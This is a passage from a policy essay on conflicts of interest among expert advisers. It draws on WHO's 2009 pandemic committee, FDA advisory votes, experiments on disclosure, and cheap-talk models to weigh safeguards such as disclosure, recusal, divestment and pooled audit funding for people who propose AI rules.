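Fineberg's committee had access to WHO's internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives. It found "no evidence of attempted or actual influence by commercial interests" on WHO's advice or decisions.

The timing of the declaration supports this conclusion. WHO waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, whereas one would expect it to have hurried if companies had been pushing it to activate their contracts. Eight of the 15 Emergency Committee members and the outside adviser answered the review's questions about their experience. Some thought WHO had declared phase 6 too late, and none thought it too early. Mackenzie recalled that several countries had made "quite an impassioned plea" in May against moving to phase 6 without good evidence. The best-documented outside pressure on WHO therefore came from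 governments that wanted it to delay.

WHO's review could not rule out subtler effects, such as an expert sincerely overrating vaccines after years of working with their makers, which neither emails nor interviews would reveal. It suggested a simpler explanation, that people in public health are trained to prevent deaths and would rather do too much than too little. This would push experts in the same direction whether or not they had company ties.

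Critics also questioned the reviewers' independence. Cohen and Carter reported that 13 of the original 29 reviewers were on the roster of experts from which WHO had drawn the Emergency Committee. One of them, Mackenzie, would have been reviewing his own work, and he resigned before the review finished. The review did criticise WHO, which counts in its favour.

The reviewers found that WHO lacked a sufficiently robust and open system for dealing with conflicts of interest, and that it had not managed those of the Emergency Committee in good time. They also criticised Chan for consulting only three of the committee's officers, instead of all the members, before moving to phase 5 in April, and WHO for taking almost five months to answer the charge that it was acting for the drug industry. They understood why WHO wanted to protect its advisers, but concluded that it should have named them from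 the start.

WHO could thus have decided honestly and still been unable to show it. In June 2010 Chan wrote that commercial interests had not entered her decision-making "for one second" (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). She was probably telling the truth, but a director-general who had given in to the companies would have written the same letter, and outsiders could not yet check who had advised her.

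### Effects on trust and vaccination

Fineberg's committee thought WHO's secrecy had reduced public trust, and the Council of Europe feared that people would ignore the next warning, but neither measured the effect. Flynn reported that by December 2009 only about 10% of people in Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Ireland had received the vaccine.

The *BMJ* investigation cannot explain those figures, because it appeared six months later. Earlier accusations that WHO was serving drug companies might help explain them, since critics were making these by the summer of 2009, before the first vaccines arrived. But people had other reasons to refuse vaccination. Most cases were mild, many people worried about side effects, and in some countries public concern had faded by the time there was enough vaccine.

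Sweden vaccinated about 60% of its population in the same pandemic, on the same advice from WHO and its secret committee. Confidence in national authorities and the way each country ran its campaign probably mattered more than anything WHO did. To isolate the effect of secrecy, a researcher would need to compare similar people who had and had not heard about it, preferably with a record of what they thought of WHO beforehand.

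Later distrust is just as hard to trace to a single cause. In August 2010, the month WHO released the names, Sweden and Finland began investigating cases of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in children who had received GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine Pandemrix. Researchers later confirmed a link. A Swede who refused the next vaccine might have done so because of the narcolepsy cases, the secret committee or both.

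### The new rules and COVID-19

The Fineberg review recommended that WHO publish the names, backgrounds and relevant relationships of Emergency Committee members when it proposed to appoint them. The public could comment while the members served a probationary period. WHO would also set clear standards for excluding people and appoint an ethics officer, but the committee's discussions would stay confidential so members could speak freely. In 2011, WHO's member states urged support for all 15 of the review's recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*.

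WHO has since named the members of its emergency committees while the committees are still working. For many other expert groups, it now publishes the names and short biographies of proposed members and invites comments before the groups meet. In 2024 countries amended the International Health Regulations to require the director-general to tell them who is on an emergency committee.

When WHO convened a committee on COVID-19 in January 2020, its membership was public. Its chairman, Didier Houssin, had been France's director general of health during the 2009 vaccination campaign. No vaccine existed yet, so no sleeping contracts depended on the committee's decision. On 22 and 23 January its members disagreed about whether to recommend declaring an emergency, and WHO did not declare one until 30 January.

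This time critics accused WHO of acting too slowly, out of deference to China. An independent panel that reported to WHO's member states in 2021 thought WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020. Publishing the advisers' company ties did not address the suspicion of political pressure. Because the discussions were confidential, outsiders could not tell which arguments had persuaded some advisers to favour waiting.

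WHO's investigation into the origin of COVID-19 caused a more familiar dispute. The international team that went to Wuhan in early 2021 included Peter Daszak, whose organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, had funded and collaborated with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. One of the team's tasks was to judge whether the virus could have escaped from a laboratory, and an escape from that institute would have badly damaged EcoHealth Alliance. The team and its Chinese counterparts called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". Daszak was one of many authors, and his interest does not show that the conclusion was wrong, but WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said on the day the report appeared that the possibility needed further investigation.

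WHO had published the team's membership, so critics could identify the conflict of interest and object to it, but Daszak stayed on the team. A permanent advisory group took over the subject later in 2021. WHO published a list of the group's proposed members, which did not include Daszak, and gave the public two weeks to comment.

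## What experiments and voting records show about interested advisers

The reviewers who cleared the WHO of serving vaccine makers could not tell whether years of work for those companies had subtly changed an adviser's judgement. Researchers have tried to measure such effects elsewhere by comparing the votes of advisers to the US drug regulator who had company ties with those of colleagues without them, and by paying volunteers to advise strangers and giving some a reason to mislead. Economists have worked out how much a sensible listener could learn from an adviser they know is biased.

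### How much a biased adviser can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something her listener needs to know, but who wants him to do something other than what is best for him. Economists call her advice "cheap talk" because giving it has no direct effect on her payoff and he cannot check it.

Suppose the right strictness for an AI rule is a number between 0 (no rule) and 1 (a total ban). An auditor knows the number, while a legislator at first considers every value equally likely. He wants the rule to match the right value, and his loss is the square of the error. The auditor's loss has the same form, but she wants the rule to be stricter than the right value by an amount b, because strict rules bring her work. The legislator knows b.

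Suppose the right value is 0.30 and the adviser's bias, b, is 0.05, so she wants the decision-maker to choose 0.35. If he believed any number she gave, she would say 0.35. If he subtracted 0.05 to allow for her bias, she would say 0.40. Discounting her exact figures cannot make them trustworthy, because she can add the discount back. But he can still trust a rough message, such as "low" or "high", as long as exaggerating would push him further than she wants.

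Each message covers an interval of values, and the legislator responds by choosing the midpoint. At the boundary between two intervals, the auditor must be equally happy with either message, or she would misreport nearby cases. Her ideal there is b above the boundary, and she is equally happy with both messages only if that ideal is halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has width w and the upper one has width v, the halfway point is (v − w)/4 above the boundary. Setting this equal to b gives v = w + 4b, so each interval is 4b wider than the one below it.

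With b at 0.05, each interval is 0.2 wider than the one below it. At most three intervals fit, with widths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. If there were four, even with no width for the lowest, the others would need 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2 and exceed the available length of 1.

| Auditor's bias (b) | Most messages she can credibly send | Cuts between them | Average squared error if the legislator takes her advice | Average squared error if she decides |
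|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | None | None | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

At any bias of 0.25 or more, the legislator learns nothing from her and does as well by guessing 0.5.

The auditor's strongest warning is her least precise message. When b, her bias toward stricter rules, is 0.05, "low" narrows the right value to a range of 0.133, but "high" covers more than half the scale. She gains nothing by understating the danger, so the person she advises can take "low" almost literally. She is tempted to overuse "high", so he can believe it only if it covers so many cases that his response is moderate. Even if she is truthful when she says the danger is high, he won't know whether the right rule is an annual audit or a ban. For a developer who wants the rule laxer by 0.05, the pattern is reversed. His messages divide the scale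 at 0.533 and 0.867, so "high" is precise and "low" is vague.

The table's last column poses a problem for opponents of guardianship. If the legislator let the auditor decide, she would always set the rule too strict by b, giving a squared error of b². That is smaller than his error when he relies on her advice, and smaller than his error from guessing as long as b is below about 0.29. This assumes that he knows her bias and that it stays the same once she has power, which Dahl doubted. The calculation also has no bearing on whether she has a right to decide.

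Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that when two informed advisers speak in turn, a listener always gains from hearing both if they are biased in opposite directions, but gains nothing from the second if both lean the same way. On this account, a legislator would learn no more from a panel of ten auditors than from one, but would learn more from a hearing with an auditor and a developer than from either alone.

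Checkable evidence helps too. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which an adviser can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. In those models, a listener who knows that the adviser would be able to prove a real danger can treat her silence as a sign that she has no proof. The listener has to know what evidence exists, so METR's list of the findings it could not discuss was useful even though it left out the findings themselves.

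With a costly signal, the auditor would lose something for each step up the scale, so she would exaggerate only when she gained more than she lost. Divestment reduces the bias b itself. An auditor who cut her bias from 0.2 to 0.05 would reduce the legislator's squared error by about three-quarters. She would benefit too, because he would be more likely to believe her when she was right.

In a 2006 experiment, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang had volunteers play a version of the game. Advisers revealed more than the theory predicts, and listeners relied on them more than it predicts. The model therefore probably underestimates how much an interested adviser will reveal, but it also overestimates how cautious most listeners are.

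### Whether company ties change drug advisers' votes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, often asks a committee of outside scientists to vote on a drug. An official reads out the members' financial ties at the start of the meeting, and the transcript records each member's vote, so researchers can check whether members with ties vote differently from the rest.

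*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting adviser declared a conflict of interest at 73% of the meetings, but members recused themselves in only about 1% of cases. The voting analysis used one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about particular drugs. It compared how members with and without financial ties voted on the same drug at the same meeting, so differences in the quality of the drugs could not distort the result.

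Members with any tie to the drug's maker or a competitor were 10% more likely than the others to vote for the drug, with a margin of error from 3% to 17%. This estimate comes from only 23 meetings, because the researchers had to leave out unanimous votes and meetings where nobody had a tie.

The clearest effect came from ties to a competitor. Members with these ties were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, even though the ties should have given them a reason to vote against it. For ties to the drug's own maker, the researchers had 11 usable meetings, and their estimate was consistent with a large effect in either direction. They suggested that the FDA might already have screened out people with large ties to the maker, or that people who accept money from any drug company might tend to be friendly to the industry. In the second case, the money would reflect the adviser's opinion rather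 than cause it.

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the members who had ties. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but no decision changed. The 31 meetings are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because removing votes can shrink the margin even when everyone agrees. If a committee votes 10–0 for a drug and three of its members have ties, removing them cuts the margin from ten votes to seven.

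The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reports that supporters of the FDA took the unchanged decisions as proof that its rules on conflicts were working. The newspaper applied the finding to all 221 meetings, but most of them had no vote that the researchers could use. The study also did not cover a 2005 meeting on painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors, where members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

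A small bias in individual votes can leave most decisions unchanged. Suppose three members of a committee of 12 have ties that raise each one's chance of voting yes from 50% to 55%. Together, these ties add an average of 0.15 yes votes, which can change the outcome only when the committee is almost evenly split.

### One company or several

The best evidence on which ties matter comes from *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), which analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it, compared with members who had no ties. Those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias,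 with odds 1.16 times as high and a wide margin of error.

If a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting yes, these odds imply a chance of about 60% for a member tied only to the drug's maker and 83% for one on the maker's advisory board. Members who had received speaking or other fees from both sides were less likely than members without ties to favour the drug, according to Milbank's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016).

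The striking figure for advisory boards may partly reflect doctors' earlier opinions, because a company is likely to invite doctors who already admire its drug. A researcher would need to know what each doctor thought beforehand to isolate the invitation's effect. An expert whom several rival companies want to hire may also differ from one who works for a single company. Still, the contrast between exclusive and mixed ties fits the idea that opposing interests partly cancel out.

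This applies only in part to AI. An evaluator paid by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI has less reason to favour any one of them than an evaluator with a single client has to favour that client. But all three companies would save money under a weaker audit law. Ties to several companies may therefore help an evaluator judge one company's model more fairly without helping her judge a rule that binds the whole industry more fairly.

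Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. A study that the FDA commissioned in 2009 found no significant link between ties and votes. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, found none on the committee for gastrointestinal drugs. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, describes how two George Mason University scholars tried to judge committees by whether their decisions surprised investors. Committees with conflicted members made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the surprise approvals. This is a doubtful test of bias, because investors who know about the members' ties would expect a biased vote and not be surprised by it.

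*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled 21 studies of medical guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and reviews. Documents with financial conflicts of interest recommended the drug or device 26% more often than those without (margin of error 9% to 44%). In 15 of the studies, the two groups of documents may also have differed in other ways, such as which drugs they covered.

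The review found only one study of professional loyalty. In it, guidelines with radiologists among their authors recommended routine breast screening about twice as often as those without. The study covered 12 guidelines, so the difference could be due to chance. The lack of evidence matters for AI because critics of evaluators worry as much about friendships and shared beliefs as about money.

The 26% figure is a reasonable rough guide to how strongly money is associated with favourable advice in medicine. It is large enough to justify keeping people with exclusive ties off a committee, but not to justify assuming that an expert with a conflict merely repeats the sponsor's view.

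Adding members of the public to an advisory panel does not guarantee its independence. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the patients and consumers who sit on FDA committees. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11% of meetings, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected votes, but a legislature that wants citizens on an AI panel should ask who funds the organisations they come from. Cambridge avoided this problem in 1976 by appointing residents with no stake in the research.

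### When disclosure makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse, because advisers exaggerate more and listeners discount the biased advice too little. Cain's thesis of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers recruited 147 students and asked some of them to guess the value of six jars of coins, which held an average of $18.16. The guessers saw the jars from about three feet away for ten seconds. Others acted as advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The guessers always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when it was too high. In half of the conflicted groups, the guesser could read how the adviser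 was paid in a large printed note under the advice.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
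| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' advice by $4, but the guessers discounted it by only about $2.50 more. Their average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further from the truth because some people discounted far too much and others far too little.

Cain gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. They may add to their figure because they expect people to discount it, as the auditor did in the economic model. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

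Disclosure's effect on advisers is better established than its harm to listeners. In the first experiment, the difference in guessers' earnings narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the jars happened to look less valuable than they were, so mild exaggeration brought some guesses closer to the truth. The researchers avoided that problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of local houses. The average price was about $190,000. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,000. A later replication found the same effect on advisers but little sign that disclosure changed the listeners' estimates. It became clear that disclosure had cost listeners money only when the replicator combined the data from both experiments.

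Listeners may find it hard to discount a number even when they know someone chose it to mislead them. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer. For the population of the United States, which was 281 million, the suggestion was either 422 million or 141 million. Some students learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answers up or down. They followed the suggestion about as closely as students who thought it was random.

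Precise forecasts from interested experts call for care. A legislator who hears that there is a 25% chance of catastrophe may intend to allow for the speaker's interests and still end up with a figure close to 25%.

### When disclosure makes advisers more honest

The advisers in the coin-jar experiment were anonymous students with no professional reputation to lose, and they could not refuse the payment that biased their advice, as real advisers often can. Medical Xpress (2014) reported an experiment in which advisers chose whether to accept a conflict of interest. 63% accepted it when nobody would find out, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. As a group, the advisers who faced disclosure gave less biased advice. This is a good argument for announcing a disclosure rule before experts accept shares or consulting work, since a later rule can only reveal interests they already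 have.

The effect of disclosure also depends on what advisers think their job requires. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure increased bias among volunteers giving financial advice, who thought self-interest was normal in that role, but reduced it among volunteers giving medical advice, who thought the patient should come first. Among professional financial and medical advisers, disclosure usually reduced bias. AI evaluators have no long-established professional code to set such expectations, so it is hard to predict whether disclosure would increase or reduce their bias.

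In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy tested whether concern for reputation also restrains advisers, using a coin-jar experiment in which clients could choose between advisers. Competition for clients reduced self-serving advice, but only when the conflict of interest was not disclosed.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the more encouraging laboratory results because they think disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. A doctor with a consulting contract usually believes her own advice, as do most AI safety advocates, so their audiences don't get that clue. The objection applies less to the experiment in which advisers turned conflicts down, because the benefit of doing so did not depend on the listener noticing anything.

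### Whether audiences discount the right advice

Doctors discount industry-funded research heavily, whether or not it is rigorous. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent summaries of invented drug trials to American internists, 269 of whom replied. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and who had funded it. The doctors noticed differences in rigour, but their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. Industry funding reduced their willingness by about as much for rigorous trials as for weak ones.

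A uniform penalty makes sense if readers suspect fraud or hidden results, which a description of the trial's methods would not reveal. It makes less sense if they are worried about poor design, because the doctors could see the design. AI companies face a similar problem when they publish careful safety research, since readers may discount it as much as they would a press release.

John Besley and colleagues found in 2017 that respectable partners do little to remove suspicion of a company's role in research. They asked participants about imaginary research partnerships on food risks that combined scientists from a university, a government agency, a campaign group and the food company Kellogg's. When Kellogg's took part, 77% of participants said something negative about the partnership, compared with 28% when no company was involved. If AI evaluation works the same way, adding a university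 or a charity to a company's project will not make the public see it as independent.

Some people penalise an adviser for having a conflict of interest even when they can see that the advice is good. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, asked 374 people to choose between two lotteries, one worth $17 on average and the other $13. An adviser always recommended the $17 lottery, and some participants learned that the adviser would earn a $10 bonus if they chose it. Among those who learned of the bonus, 33% wanted a different adviser next time, compared with 14% of the others.

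Half of the participants knew all the prizes and could work out the right choice without trusting anyone. Of these, 13% still chose the worse lottery after the disclosure, compared with 4% without it. They seem to have made the mistake of treating a claim as false because the speaker profits from it. This mistake was rare, but it cost them money. In another experiment, Sah and Feiler had advisers word their disclosure of the bonus as if it were voluntary, and participants still trusted them less.

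Disclosure can also lead people to follow advice they distrust. In *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), people chose between lotteries after hearing a recommendation from an adviser who they knew would earn a bonus if they picked the worse one. They trusted the adviser less but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because they now knew that refusing would deny the adviser the bonus. The pressure fell when they could choose in private. A legislator might feel similar pressure when a donor makes a request face to face, which is a reason to let officials consider such requests alone before answering.

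In at least one setting, admitting a bias increased trust. Sah (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, found that patients trusted surgeons more, and were more likely to choose an operation, when the surgeons told them that surgeons tend to favour surgery. A safety researcher who admits that people in her field tend to worry about AI may also gain trust, even though the admission gives her listeners a reason to discount her advice more.

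### Arguing against one's own interest

Speakers seem more credible when they argue against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had students read an interview with either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for more lenient courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for tougher ones.

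Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) found a related result using a politician's speech against industrial pollution. Students thought the politician more sincere, and agreed with him more, when they believed he had spoken to supporters of business rather than to environmentalists. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found the same pattern in 2015 research on the false rumour that President Obama's health reform would create "death panels". A correction worked best when it came from a Republican, whose party opposed the reform.

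Sah and Feiler found a more mixed result in an experiment with 541 people, where advisers would earn a bonus if the client chose the worse lottery. When advisers recommended the worse lottery, disclosure raised the share of clients who wanted a new adviser from 32% to 56%. When advisers gave up the bonus by recommending the better one, disclosure made almost no difference: the share was 20% with it and 19% without. Clients apparently gave advisers credit for the sacrifice but held the bonus against them. Clients were less suspicious when the researchers explained that the adviser had not chosen to have a bonus.

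An advocate gets credit for arguing against her interest only if the audience agrees on what that interest is. In the students' experiment, everyone knew that a criminal prefers lenient courts, but few people can work out whether the licence that Sam Altman proposed in 2023 would have helped or hurt OpenAI. A developer that wants this credit therefore has to support a rule that would obviously hurt it, such as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

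### Whom the public trusts to govern AI

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among the 1,013 AI experts Pew also surveyed, who were only a little more trusting, the figures were 55% for companies and 53% for the government.

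Distrust of the government did not make people want less regulation. In the same survey, 58% of the public worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. The public may therefore see little legitimacy in the people who would make the rules, yet still largely support having rules.

Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States. Across these countries, more people trusted the European Union to regulate AI well than trusted the United States or China.

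In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% of Americans said independent experts should test AI systems for safety, more than chose the government or the companies themselves. 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. Gallup's partner in the survey was Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. Schmidt has a low opinion of outsiders as regulators, so the sponsor's interests are unlikely to explain these answers.

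The answer about testing is less useful to legislators than it seems, because "independent" is an attractive word and respondents did not have to decide who counts as independent. Someone who chose independent experts might change her mind on learning that the developer picks and pays them. All three surveys also came before Anthropic's draft bill and the public argument over a joint slowdown.

None of these surveys shows whether a company's backing changes support for a rule, and neither do the experiments, which involved coins, houses, lotteries, drugs, food and politics. The evidence on how interested parties advise AI regulators is only descriptive. Tran and colleagues found that 38 organisations accounted for 55% of the references that commenters made to their own work. They were 13 campaign groups and other civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations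 or coalitions. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities. Regulators would have good reason to check such references, but the study does not show whether they do.

A researcher could directly and cheaply test how OpenAI's position affects support for an audit bill by showing the same bill to four randomly chosen groups. One group would be told nothing about the bill's supporters, another that OpenAI supports it, a third that OpenAI opposes it, and the last that OpenAI supports it even though it would cost the company more than its competitors. With about 1,600 people in each group, the researcher would have a good chance of detecting a change of five percentage points in support. By asking half of each group to read the bill's main clauses first, she could also find out whether people still mark a bill down because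 of who supports it when they can judge its contents for themselves.

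## Which safeguards worked, and against what

No experiment has compared safeguards for people who propose AI rules, so most of the evidence must come from past cases. People who propose rules that would benefit them can face three problems. Their judgement may be biased, outsiders may suspect bias whether or not it exists, and they may have no authority to decide. A safeguard against one of these often does nothing about the other two.

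| Case | Who stood to gain | How directly | Role | Safeguard | What happened to the proposal's standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium plan, 1946 | Consultants' employers; Baruch's mining advisers | Through employers and shares | Drafted | Congress had to consent | The US adopted it; the Soviet Union rejected it on other grounds |
| Reactor licensing, 1954–1974 | The Atomic Energy Commission | Through its duty to promote reactors | Decided | Ban on members' outside business | Distrust grew until Congress split the commission's work |
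| Genetic engineering rules, 1974–1976 | Molecular biologists | Through their own research | Drafted | Joint moratorium | Became federal rules, but a senator called the process inadequate |
| Cambridge ordinance, 1976–1977 | Nobody on the panel | Not at all | Advised | Lay review | Passed 9–0 |
| Flu pandemic, 2009 | Five of 15 committee members | Through fees, laboratory contracts and an employer | Advised | Declarations that WHO kept private | A year of suspicion, then a review that found no company influence |
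| Schmidt's AI commission, 2018–2021 | The chairman and four other members | Through investments and employers | Advised | Confidential disclosure | Many recommendations affected legislation |
| OpenAI's licence, 2023 | OpenAI | Through weaker competition | Advised | None | Congress did not act, and OpenAI dropped the idea |
| UK taskforce, 2023 | Ian Hogarth | Through his own shares | Led testing | Divestment and recusal, with details 16 months later | Critics persisted; the taskforce became a permanent institute |
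| SB 1047, 2024 | Dan Hendrycks | Through his own shares | Helped to draft | Divestment | Passed the legislature; the governor vetoed it |
| EU Code, 2024–2025 | Developers and research institutes | Through lighter duties, and through grants | Drafted, under company pressure | Independent chairs and public drafts | Most leading developers signed; Meta refused |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Anthropic | Through fewer limits on its own models | Drafted | None before the leak | Anthropic promised to revise it |
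| Joint slowdown, 2026 | Leading developers | Through lower spending | Would have decided | Request for an antitrust waiver | Customers sued, and officials were hostile |

These cases are a biased sample because people remember them for the arguments they caused. A safeguard that prevented any argument would not appear in the table.

### Three patterns and their exceptions

Hiding an interest often did more damage than the interest itself. WHO and the Atomic Energy Commission could both defend their decisions, but critics assumed the worst because both had withheld information. Schmidt's commission is the exception, because Congress took much of its advice even though the government never released his disclosure form. The commission mainly wanted more money for AI, so few people in Washington probably had a reason to investigate its chairman.

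When a text changed in favour of an interested party, it was usually because a company had bargained over the wording. Anthropic's letter changed SB 1047, and developers' threats not to sign probably softened the European Code. Rules about advisers' shareholdings would not have prevented either change. Baruch's uranium plan is an exception, because its wording changed in favour of the mine owners after his own advisers objected.

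Giving up shares rarely won over opponents, as Hogarth and Hendrycks both found, because opponents usually had other objections. The Cambridge panel did win praise from George Wald, who opposed the research. Its members had no stake in it, but they had also heard his side at length, and selling shares does not give opponents a hearing.

### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Disclosure is the least burdensome safeguard and loses almost no expertise, since few experts will refuse a post over a disclosure form. It reduces the appearance of bias only if the audience sees it in time, which WHO's audience did not. It does not remove bias and can make advisers exaggerate, so its main use against bias is to deter experts from taking on conflicts of interest.

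Recusal keeps a possibly biased vote out of a decision. If WHO had excluded all five committee members with declared interests, ten would have remained, enough to decide. A committee of five with three conflicted members would have only two left, too few to decide. Some medical panels keep the expertise of conflicted members by letting them speak but not vote. Recusal fails when a member's interest covers nearly everything the body does. An official who owned shares in several frontier developers would have to leave nearly every meeting of an AI commission.

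Divestment, meaning an actual sale or gift, removes the financial interest, so it helps against both bias and the appearance of bias. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, reports that the company's stock market filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Until the founders hand over the shares, they still have an interest in the price.

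Divestment costs the most for the experts a government may most want to hire. Suppose an engineer owns $3 million in shares and expects them to be worth $30 million in five years. If she had to sell them to take a government job, she would give up $27 million in expected gains. A colleague who thinks AI is overrated and expects the same shares to stay at $3 million would give up nothing. Government jobs with a strict divestment rule therefore tend to attract people who doubt that AI will become powerful, academics who never owned shares, and people who are already rich.

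Wei and colleagues recommend better pay and working conditions for regulators, which would offset a little of this. They also sort other kinds of influence by remedy, but they offer none for officials' tendency to agree with people who have high status or belong to their own social circle, and call for more research. Selling shares leaves those ties intact. It also doesn't give an expert authority over anyone, and neither do disclosure and recusal.

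### Balanced panels, lay review and open drafting

A balanced panel is meant to cancel out its members' biases while keeping their expertise, but a panel that is balanced on one question may be lopsided on another. An auditor may want strict tests and a large developer lenient ones, yet both could favour a high flat fee, which brings the auditor income and burdens the developer's smaller rivals. Neither has a reason to speak for a start-up on the fee. Balance also risks deadlock, and the two camps may spend their time trying to win over any neutral members, as the Cambridge city manager feared.

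Lay review gives rules more authority than any safeguard on individual experts does, provided that elected representatives appoint the reviewers and vote on the result. It also reduces bias, because the reviewers have no research or sales to protect. Specialists can still testify, so their expertise is not lost. The main drawback is delay. The Cambridge board sat for more than four months, and a frontier developer might release a new model in that time. Lay reviewers of AI would also need access to confidential evidence and capable witnesses on both sides.

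Open drafting lets outsiders trace each change and ask who wanted it. It does little to reduce the first author's bias, but it helps others find the effects of that bias. If Anthropic had published its draft bill itself, it could have received the lawyers' criticisms without a leak. Open drafting also takes longer, and negotiators who expect an audience may defend positions they would give up in private. Every new draft favours organisations that can pay someone to read it. Wei and colleagues recommend involving people from outside the industry before companies have settled which problems the rule will address, and publishing a finished draft comes too late for that.

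### Separating promotion from regulation

Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission because one body could not credibly both promote reactors and judge their safety. Wei and colleagues list a similar failure, in which an agency with two duties ends up fulfilling only one, as a form of regulatory capture. Divestment cannot resolve a conflict that comes from the agency's instructions.

American AI policy is heading towards the same arrangement. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend dangerous models and license the organisations that verify developers' safety plans, although the department also exists to promote American business. A Commerce Secretary who suspended a best-selling American model would harm the exports that the department tries to increase.

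A separate agency would be more credible when it cleared a model, and its judgement would probably be better too. But it would have to compete for the few people who understand frontier AI, and it could become too strict, because the public would blame it for accidents but seldom for delaying useful products. The agency's authority would still have to come from the legislature.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

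Paying evaluators from a common fund has better evidence behind it than the other safeguards, because researchers have tried it in a real industry. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 a court had required the state's most polluting plants to commission an audit every year. Auditors visited three times, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), though a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 ($800). Some auditors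 were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly moved 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees ($900), whatever the report said.
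3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
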